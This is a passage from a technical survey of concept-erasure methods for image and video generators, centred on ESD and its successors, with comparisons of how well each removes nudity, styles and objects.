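ESD samples its training time steps uniformly from the whole denoising process. Diffusion models form the outline of an image first and the fine detail later, so a concept may depend more on some steps than on others. Training only at the steps the concept depends on most should keep the network's behaviour at the other steps closer to the original.

*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* tested this on ESD itself. The researchers erased unsafe content using only the last 70% of the denoising steps, with 70% of the usual number of updates. This kept about 95% of the unlearning accuracy. They concluded that later steps matter more, and set different ranges for different kinds of concept:

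- the last 70% of steps for unsafe content and object classes,
- the last 50% for styles,
- the last 20% for individual instances.

The ESD test supports only the weaker conclusion that training can skip the first 30% of steps with little harm, because no matching run skipped the last 30%. Simply making fewer updates might also have done little harm, since Kim and colleagues saw almost no change in ESD's removal of nudity after 500 steps.

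The full method, KSCU, also trains some steps within its range more than others. It goes through the steps from the start of the range to the end several times, then moves the starting point one step later and repeats, so the final steps get the most training. KSCU also varies the wording of the prompt and adds noise to its embedding, so its overall results reflect the combined effect of several changes.

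It also includes a small term for the unconditional prediction, with the target ε\*(∅) − λ₁δ. The researchers added this term after generating 40 steps with the prompt "nudity woman" and the last ten with no prompt, and finding that the image still drifted toward nudity. Late in generation, the latent already shows the concept, and the unconditional prediction continues it. The target has the opposite sign to ACE's, but λ₁ never exceeds 0.005 and the term has a weight of only 0.0001 in the loss. In practice, the term is a very weak version of the *All but One* penalty.

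Selecting late steps reduces computation by less than it reduces updates, because the sampler has to run longer to reach a late step. If the stopping points are spread evenly over the last 70% of a 50-step run, the sampler takes about 33 steps on average instead of 25. The 30% cut in updates then reduces the number of passes through the network by only about a tenth.

Researchers disagree about whether late steps are the right ones. *TRCE* (2025) steers the model early in sampling, before it fills in the details, so that a malicious image never takes shape. The first of its two editing stages already redirects unsafe prompts by changing cross-attention. Late and early edits also reflect different aims, since a late edit can keep the composition and change what appears in it, while an early edit can lead to a different picture.

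*SDErasure* (Miao, Fang and colleagues) chooses the time steps separately for each concept. It argues that every concept depends on a narrow set of critical time steps, which it finds with a diffusion classifier. The classifier adds noise to an image and checks which prompt helps the model predict that noise best. If the concept's name improves the prediction at one noise level but makes no difference at another, it is better to train at the first level.

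At the chosen steps, SDErasure trains the model's score for the erased concept toward that of an anchor concept. It also works without a user-chosen anchor. An additional early-preserve loss and a concept-retain loss for other concepts protect quality. Miao and colleagues report that the method reduces FID from 9.51 to 6.74 while still removing the concept. The choice of steps may account for only part of this result, since it covers the whole method. Training ESD only at the same steps, with no added losses, would directly test the effect of step choice.

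### Preserving the model without a list

A list of concepts to keep is always far smaller than the range of things the model can draw. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, add that the result depends heavily on which concepts the list contains, and that training on them may bring back traces of the erased one. Their method penalises changes to the weights instead:

½‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ stands for the original weights. This penalty often conflicts with erasure, which has to change the weights. AEGIS applies it only when the next erasure update would carry the weights further from the original, and then removes part of that outward movement. The correction starts small, so that early training can concentrate on erasure.

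AEGIS also replaces the concept's name in the reversed-guidance formula with a learned representation, which is meant to capture the broader concept and make it harder to bring back. Li and colleagues made this change because one word represents a concept such as nudity poorly. They found that ESD's edit affected a close synonym but had little effect on more distant terms.

On ordinary prompts that had led the original model to produce nudity, ESD still produced it 20% of the time. Using the learned representation in ESD's target, with no other change, reduced this to 6%. AEGIS, the full method, also adds the penalty. Its FID was 17.4, compared with 18.2 for ESD and 16.7 for the unedited model, and its CLIP score was nearly the same as ESD's (0.303 and 0.302). The learned target therefore clearly improves removal, but AEGIS preserves ordinary images only slightly better than ESD.

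### Inputs and computing costs

The next table compares what the methods require. The last column gives the number of denoiser passes per training step after the sampler has made the latent, which is three for ESD. SDErasure is not in the table, but its concept-retain loss presumably requires a set of concepts to keep.

| Method | Concepts to keep | Other inputs | Passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
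| CRCE | Yes | related names, certainty ratings | 14 |
| ACE | Yes, 30 | pictures of the concept for CLIP, except for nudity | 8 |
| *All but One* | No | usually a replacement concept | 5 |
| KSCU | No | range of steps, prompt templates | 4 |
| AEGIS | No | none | 3, plus those for the learned representation |

The extra passes raise the total only modestly, because generating the latent already takes about 50 passes in ESD. If CRCE uses the same sampler, the total rises from about 53 to 64 passes per training step, but CRCE also computes gradients for nine predictions instead of one. ACE trains for 1,500 steps on characters but samples with 30 steps instead of 50, so its total number of passes over training is close to ESD's. *All but One* needs about a fifth as many passes as ESD, mainly because it stops after 200 training steps.

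Preparing a good list may be the greater burden. A longer list doesn't necessarily help. Increasing ACE's list from 30 to 50 characters hardly changed its scores, and CRCE did worse when it drew too many names at each step. The source of the list made more difference. When ACE used characters chosen by CLIP similarity, the erased character's score rose from 0.175 to 0.197, which means weaker erasure, but the other characters changed less, as measured by LPIPS.

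Some concepts also have no obvious neighbours. For nudity, ACE's list consists of phrases such as "a person in winter clothes" and "a woman wearing jacket". These sensibly protect the model's ability to draw clothed people, but they do not cover the medical illustrations or classical sculptures that a user might also want to keep.

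## Flow-matching, few-step, video and autoregressive generators

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model whose U-Net predicts noise. Newer open models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a transformer that predicts velocity instead, and often come in versions that generate an image in four steps. ESD's target needs only two predictions from the same latent, one with the concept's name and one without, so it is easy to write down for all of these models, though it works better on some than on others.

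### The loss with velocities

Flow matching mixes an image x_0 with noise n along a straight line:

x_t = (1 − σ_t)x_0 + σ_t n

Here σ_t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (clean image). Along this line, x_t changes at the constant rate n − x_0 as σ_t grows. The network learns to predict this rate from the latent x_t, the prompt c and the time step t. Its prediction v(x_t, c, t) is called the velocity. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the velocity. The paths tend to be straighter than in older models, so the sampler can take fewer steps.

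Ziv and Sharif write the ESD loss for these models by putting velocities where the noise predictions were:

L = ‖v_θ(x_t, c, t) − (v\*(x_t, ∅, t) − η[v\*(x_t, c, t) − v\*(x_t, ∅, t)])‖²

The two versions have the same solution. Rearranging the mixing formula gives ε = x_t + (1 − σ_t)v, and x_t cancels when one noise prediction is subtracted from the other:

ε(c) − ε(∅) = (1 − σ_t)(v(c) − v(∅))

The concept direction in velocities is therefore parallel to the one in noise predictions, and a model that reaches one target also reaches the other. The two losses weight the time steps differently. The squared error in the noise prediction is (1 − σ_t)² times the squared error in the velocity, a factor of 0.25 at σ_t = 0.5 and 0.01 at σ_t = 0.9. The velocity loss therefore gives much more weight to very noisy latents than the noise-prediction loss does. From here on, δ is the difference between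 velocities.

This algebra conflicts with a claim in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), in which Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues looked for ways to stop image generators from writing offensive words into pictures. They left ESD out of their Stable Diffusion 3 experiments, arguing that ESD relies on a fixed noise schedule, whereas Stable Diffusion 3 uses a flow-matching scheduler that adapts to its input. But the ESD loss needs only a latent, its time step and two predictions, however the scheduler chose that time step. Kumar and colleagues ran ESD only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they didn't test their prediction that it would fail on the newer model. Ziv and Sharif later ran ESD on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which also uses flow matching, and the share of images with explicit nudity fell from 24% to 8%.

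### When text and image share attention layers

The choice of layers is harder to carry over. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX join text and image tokens into one sequence, and every token attends to every other. They have no separate cross-attention layers, so ESD-x, which trains only such layers, has no exact counterpart.

In a joint-attention model, the text tokens also change as they pass through the network. They pick up information from the image in the first layer, and later layers receive the mixture. An edit to their keys and values can therefore depend on the image as well as the text. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each cross-attention layer received the same vectors from the text encoder, whatever the image looked like.

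One option is to train the query, key and value matrices of the joint layers, but self-attention also uses these matrices. Kumar and colleagues faced the same issue with a method that dampens individual neurons. They applied it to queries, keys and values in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, but only to keys and values in models with cross-attention. In models with separate weights for text and image tokens, training could be limited to the key and value matrices for the text tokens. *FADE* edits exactly these matrices in the video model HunyuanVideo-1.5, though with a formula instead of the ESD loss.

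EraseAnything, which Gao, Lu and colleagues published in 2025, is an erasure method designed for flow-matching transformers. It trains LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product the model adds to a frozen weight matrix, and combines the ESD loss with a loss on attention. Ziv and Sharif, who reuse the attention loss, describe how it works. For a prompt that names the concept, it takes the attention map and adds up the weights that all tokens give to the concept's own tokens, such as "nude". In outline,

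L_attn = Σ_i Σ_j A_ij

where i runs over all text and image tokens, j runs over the concept's tokens, and A_ij is the attention that token i pays to token j. Reducing this sum weakens the name's influence inside the network. It doesn't use δ, so it can still help when δ is unreliable. One likely weakness is that a text encoder mixes information between words, so the tokens next to "nude" can carry some of its meaning, and the loss leaves those alone.

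According to *FlowErase-RL*, EraseAnything also uses a contrastive loss and a two-level optimisation procedure. It is therefore a considerably more complicated method than ESD.

### ESD compared with methods built for these models

Ziv and Sharif tested both methods on 1,000 sexually explicit prompts, which they chose over I2P because I2P's prompts are milder. They tuned the negative guidance scale and learning rate for each method. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet found an exposed body part at a threshold of 0.2.

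| Model | Sampling steps | Unedited | ESD | EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28 | 24.32 | 8.22 | 14.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 4 | 32.32 | 15.04 | 29.92 |
| FLUX Dev | 50 | 25.62 | 5.72 | 8.16 |
| FLUX SCFM | 4 | 32.82 | 8.42 | 16.28 |
| FLUX Schnell | 4 | 23.48 | 17.88 | 16.08 |

ESD removed more nudity than EraseAnything on four of the five models, although it was designed for U-Nets. On the two full-step models, ESD barely changed HPSv2, an image score trained on human preferences, which fell from 0.2905 to 0.2877 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and rose slightly on FLUX Dev. EraseAnything removed more violence than ESD, at least on the three four-step models. On FLUX Schnell, Q16 flagged 60% of images before editing, 54% after ESD and 36% after EraseAnything.

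Both methods look less effective when measured with a second detector, the safety checker from early Stable Diffusion releases. It flagged 54% of Large's images before editing and 39% after ESD. This checker compares the whole image with a set of unsafe concepts in CLIP's embedding space, so it probably flags suggestive images in which NudeNet finds nothing exposed.

ESD looks much weaker in *FlowErase-RL*, which ran it on FLUX Schnell, a few-step model, with 12 sampling steps. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 602 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 419 after ESD and 360 after EraseAnything. ESD's 30% reduction is close to the 24% in the table for Schnell, whereas ESD achieved a 78% reduction on FLUX Dev. The baselines also ran with untuned default settings. The weak result therefore reflects the choice of model more than any problem with flow matching.

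The object results in *FlowErase-RL* are worse still for ESD. After ESD erased one of ten classes, a classifier recognised the erased class and the other nine equally poorly, at 55% of their previous rates, so the edit damaged objects in general rather than the target class specifically. For Van Gogh's style, a classifier ranked the painter in its top three for 4% of images after ESD, but there is no figure for the unedited model for comparison.

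*FlowErase-RL* trains the model with image scores instead of a concept direction. It generates a group of images for a prompt, scores them, and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. For nudity, the score combines a detector's output with the CLIP similarity between the image and a clean version of the prompt. For unrelated prompts, a separate score rewards images that match their captions and stay close to reference images. Training switches between the two scores depending on how far erasure has progressed.

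The method left 53 exposed body parts, with an FID slightly better than the original model's. The erased classes were recognisable less than 1% as often as before, and the other classes 98% as often. Unlike ESD, the method needs a detector or paired prompts, and it must generate complete images during training. It also harmed image quality more on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it cut the number of exposed body parts from 743 to 29 but raised FID from 35 to 56.

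### Combining several edits in one model

*FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used the same FLUX Schnell set-up to test ESD on erasing nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten object classes together. ESD left 482 exposed body parts, compared with 419 when it erased fewer concepts at once, and the target objects were recognisable 85% as often as before erasure, compared with 55%.

They instead train a separate edited model for each concept and then distil all twelve into one LoRA adapter. The student generates an image from a prompt that names one of the concepts, and at every step it learns to match the prediction of that concept's teacher. The original model is the teacher for everyday captions, from which the researchers removed words that refer to erased concepts. Concepts that are harder to erase receive more training steps and a larger weight.

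With teachers from *FlowErase-RL*, the combined model left 66 body parts and reduced the recognition rate of the erased objects to 0.6% of its original level. Adding the original model as a teacher to protect everyday images improved FID from 45.3 to 41.4, but raised the remaining nudity from 11% to 33% of the original level. Adjusting the weights during training brought nudity back down to 11%, with an FID of 42.1.

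Sun and colleagues also used this procedure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD models as the teachers. NudeNet detected 621 body parts before editing, 357 with the ESD model for nudity and 356 with the student distilled from all twelve ESD models. The student's FID was somewhat higher (35.5 compared with 33.8). Merging the ESD edits through distillation therefore did not weaken the erasure of nudity, but there are no matching figures for the other eleven concepts.

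### What few-step distillation does to the concept direction

A few-step model is distilled from an ordinary model. It starts as a copy and learns to reach a similar image in about one to four large steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo learned this from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an adversarial method, in which a second network scores how real the images look. FLUX Schnell comes from a related method, but its developers haven't disclosed its teacher. To get a FLUX pair with a known teacher, Ziv and Sharif trained FLUX SCFM from FLUX Dev, using a gentler technique that teaches the model to cover two small steps in one.

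Few-step students produced explicit images more often than their teachers even before erasure. The rate rose from 24% for Large to 32% for Turbo, and from 26% for FLUX Dev to 33% for FLUX SCFM, although the researchers had filtered unsafe pictures out of SCFM's training images. This higher starting point accounts for part of the gap after erasure. ESD removed 78% of the nudity from FLUX Dev and nearly as much, 74%, from SCFM. It removed 66% from Large but only 53% from the more heavily distilled Turbo.

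The number of steps also affects edited models. After erasure with EraseAnything, cutting FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 raised the rate of explicit images from 8.2% to 10.0%. After erasure with ESD, cutting Large from 28 steps to 16 raised the rate from 8.2% to 8.6%.

Ziv and Sharif looked for the cause in three places. They first checked whether learning to take large steps and learning to erase pull the weights in opposite directions. The average cosine between the gradients of the two losses always stayed within 0.016 of zero, so they found no direct conflict. But they ran this check only on SCFM, the technique that interferes least with erasure.

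They then measured the models' sensitivity by adding a small random change to the latent or the weights and recording how much the predicted velocity moved. FLUX Schnell was four to five times as sensitive as FLUX Dev, and Turbo about twice as sensitive as Large, while SCFM hardly differed from its teacher. The few-step models were most sensitive at high noise levels. An ESD update to such a model is more likely to have side effects, since a small change in the weights alters the output more.

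Finally, they added noise to real photographs, used the few-step model and a full-step model from the same family to compute the concept direction δ for "nudity" on the same latents, and compared the two directions.

| Few-step model | Compared with | Cosine between the directions | Length of δ relative to the full-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.30 | 1.2 to 3.9 times |
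| FLUX Schnell | FLUX Dev | 0.07 | 2 to 5 times |
| FLUX SCFM | FLUX Dev | 0.64 | about 1.4 times |

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. Schnell's figure is the hardest to interpret because FLUX Dev may not be its teacher.

### How guidance enlarges δ

Ziv and Sharif attribute much of this change to guidance. Turbo and Schnell use no classifier-free guidance when they generate images. Their training taught them to reproduce the output of a guided teacher in a single pass, so the student's conditional prediction is approximately

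v(c) ≈ v\*(∅) + ωδ\*

where v\* and δ\* belong to the full-step teacher and ω is the guidance scale used in distillation. Nothing trains the student's unconditional prediction directly, but it shifts as well because it comes from the same weights. If it has drifted by u, the student's concept direction is

δ ≈ ωδ\* − u

Guidance alone multiplies the direction's length by ω without rotating it, so any rotation must come from the drift u or from errors in the student's imitation.

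Researchers can test the effect of guidance separately in FLUX Dev. It also produces guided images in one pass, but it takes the guidance scale as an input, so the scale can be changed without changing the weights. Raising the scale from 1.0 to 3.5 increased the length of δ from 17.8 to 64.1, or 3.6 times, very close to the formula's prediction of 3.5 times. In FLUX SCFM, raising the scale from 1 to 5 increased the length 4.8 times. The cosine between FLUX Dev's direction and Schnell's barely changed, from 0.055 to 0.068. Guidance therefore explains the increase in length in these models well, but it explains very little of the rotation.

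The rotation is less surprising given how small δ is. The velocities have lengths of around 700, so at a scale of 1 the two predictions in FLUX Dev differ by only 2 or 3% of their length. An unrelated drift of a few percent in either prediction can turn δ far from its original direction. For Turbo, a cosine of 0.30 combined with the lengths in the table suggests that δ contains only about 0.4 to 1.2 times the teacher's direction. Most of its extra length would then lie in other directions, so guidance may explain less of the change for Turbo than for FLUX.

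Ziv and Sharif found that EraseAnything worked less well when erasing at a guidance scale of 1. The rate of explicit images rose from 8.2% to 13.8% on FLUX Dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% on FLUX SCFM, with almost no change in image quality. If the enlargement were harmful, erasing at this scale should have helped.

A short calculation suggests why. Let δ₁ be FLUX Dev's concept direction at a scale of 1. People use the model at a scale of 3.5, where its output for the concept's name lies about 3.5δ₁ from the unconditional prediction. Training at a scale of 1 with η = 1 moves the output by 2δ₁. If the same shift applies at 3.5, the output still lies 1.5δ₁ from the unconditional prediction, toward the concept. Training at 3.5 moves the output by 7δ₁, which puts it 3.5δ₁ past the unconditional prediction, away from the concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the sampler multiplies the edit by α afterwards,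 but FLUX Dev has no such step. A model with built-in guidance therefore needs a longer δ, so the rotation and the sensitivity are better candidates for the cause of the trouble. Ziv and Sharif describe their measurements as diagnostic and don't claim to have established the cause.

### DICE

Their remedy, DICE (Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure), keeps the ESD loss at η = 1 and takes δ from a frozen copy of the few-step model, rotated or not. It changes the latents on which training takes place and adds two losses:

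L_ESD + λ₁L_attn + λ₂‖v_θ(x_t, c, t) − v\*(x_t, c, t)‖²

L_attn is EraseAnything's attention loss, and the last term holds the model near its frozen copy.

ESD normally obtains its latents by running the model's sampler partway. A four-step sampler stops at only a few noise levels, most of them high, and a one-step sampler gives only pure noise. Training is then concentrated at the noise levels where few-step models are most sensitive. DICE instead uses the frozen model to generate a finished picture of the concept, then mixes it with fresh noise at a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The latent lies on the straight line between the picture and the noise, as in flow-matching training. ESD's variant for erasing *The Starry Night* prepares its latents similarly but starts from an existing painting.

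DICE trains LoRA adapters on the joint-attention layers for 100 steps, which takes about five minutes on one H100 processor. The table compares it with ESD on the same explicit prompts. The first two measures are percentages of flagged images, and a higher HPSv2 score is better.

| Model | Method | NudeNet | Safety checker | HPSv2, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Unedited | 32.32 | 66.46 | 0.2874 |
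| | ESD | 15.04 | 56.92 | 0.2845 |
| | DICE | 3.24 | 43.08 | 0.2830 |
| FLUX Schnell | Unedited | 23.48 | 56.22 | 0.2909 |
| | ESD | 17.88 | 47.06 | 0.2796 |
| | DICE | 4.56 | 26.90 | 0.2887 |
| FLUX SCFM | Unedited | 32.82 | 70.74 | 0.2781 |
| | ESD | 8.42 | 46.26 | 0.2784 |
| | DICE | 5.26 | 42.20 | 0.2774 |

DICE reduced the share of images that NudeNet classed as explicit on all three few-step models to below the 5.7% that ESD reached on FLUX Dev. On Turbo, it cut the number of explicit images by 90%. The safety checker still flagged 43% of Turbo's images, so many of them probably remained suggestive. With five attempts per prompt, 12% of prompts produced at least one explicit image, down from 59%.

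Erasure lowered image quality only slightly at four steps, but Turbo lost more when it generated in a single step, with HPSv2 falling from 0.2551 to 0.2425. Erasing violence also lowered quality more. The share of Turbo's images that Q16 flagged fell from 56% to 22%, and HPSv2 fell from 0.2874 to 0.2746.

One ablation again took the latents from the model's own sampler. The other replaced the loss that holds the model near its frozen copy with the ordinary flow-matching loss, which trains the output toward n − x_0.

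| Model | Version | NudeNet | HPSv2, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Full DICE | 3.24 | 0.2830 |
| | Latents from the sampler | 2.66 | 0.2652 |
| | Ordinary flow-matching loss | 12.54 | 0.2772 |
| FLUX Schnell | Full DICE | 4.56 | 0.2887 |
| | Latents from the sampler | 8.02 | 0.2794 |
| | Ordinary flow-matching loss | 10.26 | 0.2884 |
| FLUX SCFM | Full DICE | 5.26 | 0.2774 |
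| | Latents from the sampler | 1.34 | 0.2650 |
| | Ordinary flow-matching loss | 6.00 | 0.2753 |

Latents from the sampler removed even more nudity on Turbo and SCFM but visibly damaged the images, so the straight path mainly protects image quality. Training at high noise erased the concept very well on two of the three models, which is also evidence against the idea that a distorted δ at high noise prevents erasure.

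The printed formulas suggest that both losses use the concept prompt, which would explain the poor result with the ordinary flow-matching loss. In DICE, x_0 is a picture of the concept, so the ordinary loss would train the model to produce that picture when prompted with the concept's name, which directly opposes erasure.

Holding the model near its frozen copy on the same prompt also opposes erasure, though in a more controlled way. For a single latent, the output that minimises the sum of the ESD loss and this preservation term is v\*(c) − (1 + η)δ/(1 + λ₂). At η = 1 and λ₂ = 1, this is the unconditional prediction, the same kind of neutral target that SDD uses. The preservation term may therefore work partly by reducing the effective η.

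None of these variants removes the attention loss, so its contribution is unknown. The attention loss can't be enough by itself, because EraseAnything combines it with the ESD loss and 30% of the images on Turbo were still explicit.

### Video

Video generators pose an additional problem because a concept can be absent from most of a clip and still appear in a few frames. *FADE* addresses this in Wan2.1, a flow-matching model. Wan2.1 takes in text through cross-attention, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, so both ESD variants have direct counterparts in it.

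The direct ports of ESD erased little and reduced video quality. With nine object classes targeted in one model, a classifier recognised the named class in 78% of frames before editing, 66% after ESD-x and 64% after ESD-u. The Fréchet video distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID, rose from 147 to 221 and 254, respectively. Erasing all the classes together may explain part of these poor results, since ESD also became much weaker on FLUX Schnell when erasing twelve concepts.

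*FADE* works in two stages. The first uses a formula to change the cross-attention keys and values so that each concept's name acts like a harmless substitute. This leaves the concepts largely visible. In the second stage, the edited model serves as the frozen teacher for ESD training, and a small adapter for each concept learns to match the teacher's reversed guidance at η = 1. The teacher also generates the training latents, whereas in ESD the model being trained generates them.

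The adapter's strength varies with the position of the frame and the time step. To make it act on the frames that need it, the method computes the ESD error separately for each frame. Call this e_f, the mean squared difference between output and target over the tokens of frame f. The full loss is

L_ESD + 0.5 · (mean of the three largest e_f) + 0.5 · L_keep + 0.1 · L_flicker

L_keep holds predictions for neutral prompts, and for prompts about the other erased concepts, close to the teacher's. L_flicker penalises sudden changes in the adapter's strength from one frame to the next. Averaging over all frames would let many good frames offset one bad one. In pilot runs, using only the worst frame made training unstable. The training clips have just five frames in compressed form, so the worst three are more than half of the clip.

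After training, *FADE* measures how similar a prompt's words are to each erased concept and switches on the matching adapters. The named class appeared in 4.9% of frames, compared with 15.5% for the best competing method, and FVD rose only to 159. The next table shows the effect of removing parts of the method. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a clip's worst frame and its average.

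| Version | Frames with the erased class (%) | Gap | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 | 2.7 | 159 |
| Same strength in every frame | 4.2 | 8.5 | 183 |
| Original model as teacher | 17.1 | 8.2 | 225 |
| One adapter for all concepts | 1.8 | 0.9 | 729 |

An adapter that treats every frame alike has a slightly better average but much larger lapses in individual frames, which a clip-level score would not show. The single shared adapter has the best removal scores only because it ruined the model.

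Starting from a partly edited teacher improved results on every measure, probably because the name contributes less in such a teacher. δ is then shorter and the target closer, so a short run with a small adapter is more likely to reach it.

NudeNet flagged nudity in 84% of the original model's frames on the I2P prompts and in 19% of the edited model's frames. The original model's rate is far higher than any reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on those prompts, so the two models' results aren't comparable.

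*FADE* also lacks one advantage of ESD, because anyone who downloads the complete system can recover the original model, as with sampling-time safeguards. The adapters stay separate from the model, and the first-stage edit fades out late in generation by blending in the original weights, so a user needs both sets of weights.

### Models that generate images token by token

Autoregressive image generators don't remove noise at all. They represent an image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each standing for a small part of the picture, and predict them one after another. For each position the network outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Shakibania and colleagues apply ESD's formula to these logits in their method, Obliviate:

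z_target = z\*(∅) − η(z\*(c) − z\*(∅))

Logits are log probabilities up to a constant, so the target probability of a token is proportional to p(∅)^(1+η)/p(c)^η, where p(∅) and p(c) are the teacher's probabilities for that token without and with the concept's name. This has the same form as ESD's image density, with the advantage that the target is a proper distribution at any η, because the total over a finite vocabulary is always finite.

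A made-up vocabulary of four tokens shows how the formula behaves at η = 1.

| Token | Empty prompt | Concept's name | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.80000 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.10000 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.199 | 0.09999 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.06 |

Token A, which the name makes more likely, loses most of its probability. Token D almost never occurs with either prompt, but because the name makes it even rarer, it becomes about 60 times as likely as with the empty prompt. ESD's image density has the same flaw. A larger η strengthens both the drop in A and the rise in D.

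The formula also depends on what its two predictions have in common. In a diffusion model, both start from the same latent. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it. An earlier method, EAR, compared a sequence generated with the concept's name to another generated without it. After a few tokens the two sequences represent different pictures, so the difference between their logits mostly reflects the pictures and not the name. When Shakibania and colleagues tried to erase Coca-Cola from the model Liquid this way, image quality collapsed before the brand disappeared.

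In Obliviate, the frozen teacher generates an image of the concept, then predicts each of its tokens twice, once with the concept's name in the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Both passes use the same image tokens, so only the name differs. Without it, the teacher tends to favor neutral continuations even when the preceding tokens already depict part of the concept, so the logits differ most at the tokens that sustain the concept.

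ESD trains on one time step per update, but a transformer can predict all the tokens of a finished sequence in a single pass, so the training loss here covers the whole sequence. With single-token updates, the Coca-Cola brand remained after 40 training steps, whereas full-sequence updates had begun to remove it within 20.

At each position, the loss is the KL divergence between the target probabilities and the student's. Many image tokens look nearly alike, and matching the whole distribution leaves the probability spread over them. Training the student to predict a single token picked from the target would favor that token over similar ones, which would change the model in places unrelated to the concept.

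Shakibania and colleagues tested Obliviate on Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro. On the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts, the rate of explicit images from Liquid fell from 91.58% to 3.15%. Brand detections dropped to nearly zero on all three models.

The training sequences all come from the teacher, so they all contain the concept. If the edited model avoids the concept from the first few tokens, it has to continue from a beginning that was absent from the training data.

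## What measurements of edited models show

Most of the results so far come from papers that proposed a rival method and ran ESD as a baseline. Several groups have since compared ESD with other methods under one protocol. They tested many more concepts, and some also tested whether ESD removes a concept from the model or only stops the model from drawing it when its name is in the prompt.

### Redirecting guidance or lowering probability

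In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) describe two ways an edit could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers generation toward the concept, but the model could still generate the concept if something other than the prompt led it there. In destruction-based removal, images of the concept become improbable whatever the prompt, so the model produces something nearby even though guidance still points toward the concept.

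As a hypothetical example, suppose a model draws a church for 95% of prompts that say "church" and for 30% of prompts for a village square. Avoidance could cut the first rate to zero and leave the second unchanged. Removal would cut both, and would probably also make the model worse at drawing castles and town halls, which look somewhat like churches.

ESD is derived from the density p(x)/p(c|x)^η, which penalises any image of the concept and so describes removal. But its loss sets a target only for the model's predictions when prompted with the concept's name, so avoidance is enough to satisfy it.

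Lu and colleagues, who include two of ESD's original developers, edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase ten objects and three painting styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). They compared ESD with five other methods:

- UCE and RECE calculate new cross-attention weights with a formula.
- Gradient ascent trains the model to make images of the concept less likely.
- The task-vector method trains a copy to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights the opposite way.
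- STEREO trains against a wider range of prompts for the concept.

Classifiers then looked for the concept in images made from ordinary prompts. They recognised it in 78% of the unedited model's images.

| Method | Erased concept recognised (%) | Unrelated concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 60.4 |
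| STEREO | 0.0 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 52.2 |

All the methods look nearly perfect in the first column, but in the second, the first four rows are at 70% or more and the rest are at 60% or less. This fits the distinction, since lowering a concept's probability everywhere should do more damage than redirecting one prompt. Lu and colleagues class ESD and UCE as avoidance and gradient ascent as removal, but note that task vectors and STEREO behave like one or the other depending on the test.

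Researchers have recovered erased concepts from ESD models, more often from ESD-x than from ESD-u. This contradicts Gandikota and colleagues' 2023 claim that users can't circumvent the erasure.

### What the model draws instead

Lu and colleagues also studied how the replacement images changed as they increased the strength of each edit. At each strength, they generated 25 images per concept, averaged the images' CLIP embeddings, and measured how far this average had moved from the original model's.

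With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, and the images often converged on one consistent substitute. With ESD, the distance levelled off and the images stayed varied, much like those the model makes from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues take the ESD result as a sign of redirected guidance. If the name no longer guides the sampler toward any particular kind of image, the result depends on the starting noise and differs each time. The sampler should instead keep producing the same neighbouring kind of image if guidance still led toward churches but churches had become improbable.

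The resemblance to empty-prompt images also suggests that these ESD models fell short of their training target. Perfect training at η = 1 would steer images systematically away from the concept. Images like these would result if training moved the model's predictions only about half the distance to the target. Drift in the unconditional prediction could also produce the resemblance.

However, varied replacements can't show that the model retains the concept. A model that had never learned about churches would also produce varied images, because the word would be meaningless to it. The test gives evidence about what happened to the guidance, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that its results can be misleading even on that question, because avoidance sometimes also produces consistent substitutes.

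### Descriptions in place of names

A more direct test is to describe the concept without naming it. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia did this in *EMMA* (2025) for 206 concepts, including 79 everyday objects. They had ChatGPT write the descriptions, such as "a loyal companion with a wagging tail" for "dog", and generated 30 images per prompt. The table shows how often a classifier found the object. The last column divides the rate after ESD by the rate before.

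| Prompt | Unedited (%) | ESD (%) | Share remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94 | 10 | 11 |
| Name with a prefix, such as "cutecat" | 76 | 9 | 12 |
| Synonym or nickname | 59 | 18 | 30 |
| Short description | 71 | 32 | 46 |
| Long description | 77 | 38 | 50 |

After ESD, the model kept about half of its ability to draw an object from a description, but only a ninth of its ability to draw it by name. This is good evidence that, for objects, ESD mostly breaks the link between the name and the image. The paper describes ESD as changing cross-attention weights, so it probably tested ESD-x. ESD-u might do better, since it suppressed synonyms more thoroughly in *MACE*'s tests.

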